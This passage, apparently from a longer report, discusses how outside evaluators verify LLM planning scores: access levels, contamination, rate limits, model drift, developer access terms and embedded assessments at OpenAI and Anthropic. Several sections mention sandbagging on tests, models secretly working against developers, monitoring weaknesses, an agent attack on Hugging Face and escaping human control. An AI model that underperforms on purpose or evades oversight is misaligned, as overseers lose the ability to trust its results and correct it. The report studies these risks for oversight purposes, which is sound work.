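| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | What a planning tester could newly check |
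|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, raw reasoning, versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, tools and permissions, brief statements about the developer's own tests | Coverage before launch; whether a refusal hid a plan; which tools the developer lists |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities | Tool configurations, settings, methods of the developer's tests | Whether the developer's score is reproducible; indirect signs of contamination |
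| AL3 | Activations and gradients | Contents of the training data, design of the agent software, full test records | Contamination; the whole harness; the internal process behind a plan |

Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each token, and gradients show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

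Measuring coverage on new tasks requires only the ability to send prompts, so the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues didn't even need AL1. Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries some measurements need. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether an action is allowed, a tester needs about 84 samples to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 points. If the model answers without reasoning first, one query with log-probabilities gives the rate. Log-probabilities help less with whole plans, because the chance of a given plan depends on the reasoning the model happened to write before it.

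Undisclosed tools are harder to check for because, through an interface, a model that plans in its own reasoning can look the same as one that calls a search program on the developer's servers. The tool lists at AL1 and the configurations at AL2 show only what the developer says it runs. Server logs from the test itself would be better evidence. Without them, a tester can look for indirect signs, such as a score that doesn't drop at all after renaming, though a strong language model might also keep its score.

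The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes controlled querying, which could let an evaluator search for a distinctive line from each task file without receiving a copy of the data. The search could still miss renamed or paraphrased tasks. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no leading company that had gone beyond AL1 disclosure of its training data. AL1 covers only general matters, such as excluded sources and included topics.

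Log-probabilities offer a weaker check, if the interface also returns them for text the tester supplies. The order of the facts in a PDDL task file doesn't affect the task, so if a model finds the published order far more likely than shuffled versions, it may have been trained on the file. The published order might also be more likely because it is a natural one, so the tester should repeat the comparison with new tasks from the same generator.

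At AL1, a tester can read the model's raw reasoning, though it may not reflect how the model found its plan. Testing whether changes to the model's activations change the plan requires AL3. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried AL3 access on closed models.

### Obstacles during a test

A tester using an interface controls neither the model nor the servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits, which cap how much a user can request in a given time, can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. If a limit allows one attempt per task instead of ten, a gap between two models may have to be nearly twice as large before the test can reliably detect it.

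Rate limits can also change the score. Suppose a model would solve 245 of 360 tasks (68.1%), but the 40 longest answers hit the limit, including 10 that would have been valid. The score falls to 65.3% if the tester counts the missing answers as failures and rises to 73.4% if the tester drops those tasks.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their models and the surrounding software. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and monitor the interface automatically for changes.

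Such changes also affect developers' own comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that its figures for older models come from recent versions of them and may differ slightly from those published earlier. If an older model has gained 3 points since its launch, a newer model's lead over it will be 3 points smaller than if it were calculated from the older model's launch score. If the older model has got worse, the lead will be larger. A tester can detect large changes by running the same set of tasks at the start and end of the test.

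A provider might also send some requests to a weaker model when its servers are busy. If the main model solves 68% of tasks and the weaker one solves 45%, sending a fifth of the requests to the weaker one lowers the score to 63.4%. That drop is larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner. If the provider did this only while the tester was running the older of two models, the newer model's improvement would look too large.

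Safeguards can also lead testers to mix results from two models. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Because they sometimes interfere with harmless requests, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex let users retry a prompt on a less capable model. A planning task about breaking into a computer network could trigger the safeguards, and a tester who retried such tasks on the less capable model without recording the switch would report a single score for both models.

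Short testing periods are common before a release. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun failures. A planning tester may not have time to fix an extractor that lowers the score by rejecting good plans. The tester may also resort to public tasks that the model has already seen in training, which raises the score. Rate limits also matter more when the period is short, since 3,600 answers of 65,000 tokens each take about eight days at 20,000 tokens a minute.

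During a longer test period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version quite different from the one the evaluator saw.

### Ability that a test fails to bring out

Under-elicitation means a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. In the studies of planning, the most common reason is a poor prompt or harness. A better prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the plain-language tasks by 20 points. Refusals are another reason, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mystery Blocksworld. Evaluators can test a version of the model trained without refusals to see whether it could have planned.

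Suppose a developer reports 70% coverage and an outsider gets 50%. The outsider's result doesn't refute the claim if the developer used a better prompt, a larger token budget or another version of the model. To test the claim, the outsider needs the developer's model version, harness and token budget, and tasks from the same source. A significantly lower score would then be strong evidence against the claim. If the developer won't provide these details, the claim remains unverified, and readers have little reason to rely on it.

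If the tester has ruled out cheating and contamination, high scores are less ambiguous than low ones, because a poor prompt can hide planning ability but can't make a model produce hundreds of valid plans for new tasks. Progress can still look greater than it is if a developer tests the new model with a carefully tuned harness and the old one with a bare prompt.

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, it would have to recognise when it was being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment and showing considerable awareness of its situation. This awareness makes sandbagging possible but isn't evidence that it happened.

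A model's raw reasoning may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming, unless the text omits this. With fine-tuning access, an evaluator could run a stronger check by training the model briefly on a few valid plans and then testing it on other planning tasks. A large improvement would suggest that the model could already plan, since a few examples are unlikely to teach it how.

If an evaluator checks for sandbagging with many examples, the model might learn the ability during the check, as Belcamino and colleagues' small model did in the domains it trained on. The evaluator should therefore use few examples and test the model in a domain they don't cover.

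### METR's terms with OpenAI

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how an outside test can depend on what the developer provides. OpenAI gave METR an interface for accessing the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to setting up Codex and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. This resembles the model access at AL1. The access METR lists doesn't include fine-tuning, log-probabilities or training data. With the same access, someone testing planning could measure coverage and read the model's reasoning but couldn't search the training data for contamination.

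METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review was to check for confidential information and trade secrets. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it can freely publish the parts of the report based only on information that is now public.

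OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This right also makes the confidential parts of the work weaker evidence than a study anyone can repeat. There is no sign that OpenAI used this right to change the findings, but readers can't tell from a published report what a developer would have blocked.

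METR publishes criticism of developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey cited in the report had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Access has also improved since METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement that METR had piloted informal tests with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements or access commitments. The same post quotes an assessment of GPT-4, according to which evaluators would need access to the final model and would have to do their own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgement. METR did have access to the final model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

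### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to limit access to their models. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and deeper access could help someone reconstruct some of its parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another, and a dishonest one could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Preparing access and supervising visitors also takes time from staff who may be busy with a release.

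Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks. Evaluators can run their experiments through a controlled interface while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements limit leaks, and a dedicated contact person saves staff time. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could achieve AL2 today. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should remain confidential, which they see as a reason to let qualified auditors examine them.

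Much of the information evaluators need to check planning ability is less sensitive than the model's parameters. For example, a developer can name the exact version and settings used to produce a score without revealing how it built the model. The harness is harder to share because its design may be a trade secret. The developer could let evaluators run their own tasks through the harness without showing them its code. Evaluators could then measure the harness's coverage but could not rule out a hidden planner.

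### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments let outsiders work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) argues for them and recommends that they be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under its proposal, developers could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings they disliked.

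Two early pilots were small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

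In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access as well. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. These principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

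In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Outside evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish.

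Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. This is reasonable because a firm with other contracts at stake has more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

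OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work differs considerably:

| Organisation | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Checks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and tests the monitoring of its models |
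| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Goodfire's work may be a step towards AL3, though outsiders learn less from an assessment written mainly for the developer's own staff.

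Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve an assessment team's members and choose which employees they speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

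Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it doesn't meet the original commitment.

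Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this account.

An embedded evaluator could check parts of a planning claim that are almost impossible to check from outside. They could use server logs to see whether a classical planner ran during a test said to involve no tools. In internal records, they might find that the developer tried 30 prompts and published the best result. They could also look at plans rewarded in training for signs of a flawed verifier. METR's access at OpenAI includes records of the model's attempts during training and testing, but METR is using them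 to look for misbehaviour. None of the four announced assessments at OpenAI aims to verify a planning score.

### Legal requirements

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The January paper on access levels treats AL1 as the minimum under the Code but notes that other readings are possible.

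Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Charnock and colleagues write that the law also requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September also provides for outside assessments, but it is voluntary.

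These arrangements all concern safety, and none requires anyone to verify a planning score. An evaluator might test planning, for example, to judge whether a model could escape human control. But a developer could pass every required assessment and still advertise a coverage figure that no outsider has reproduced.
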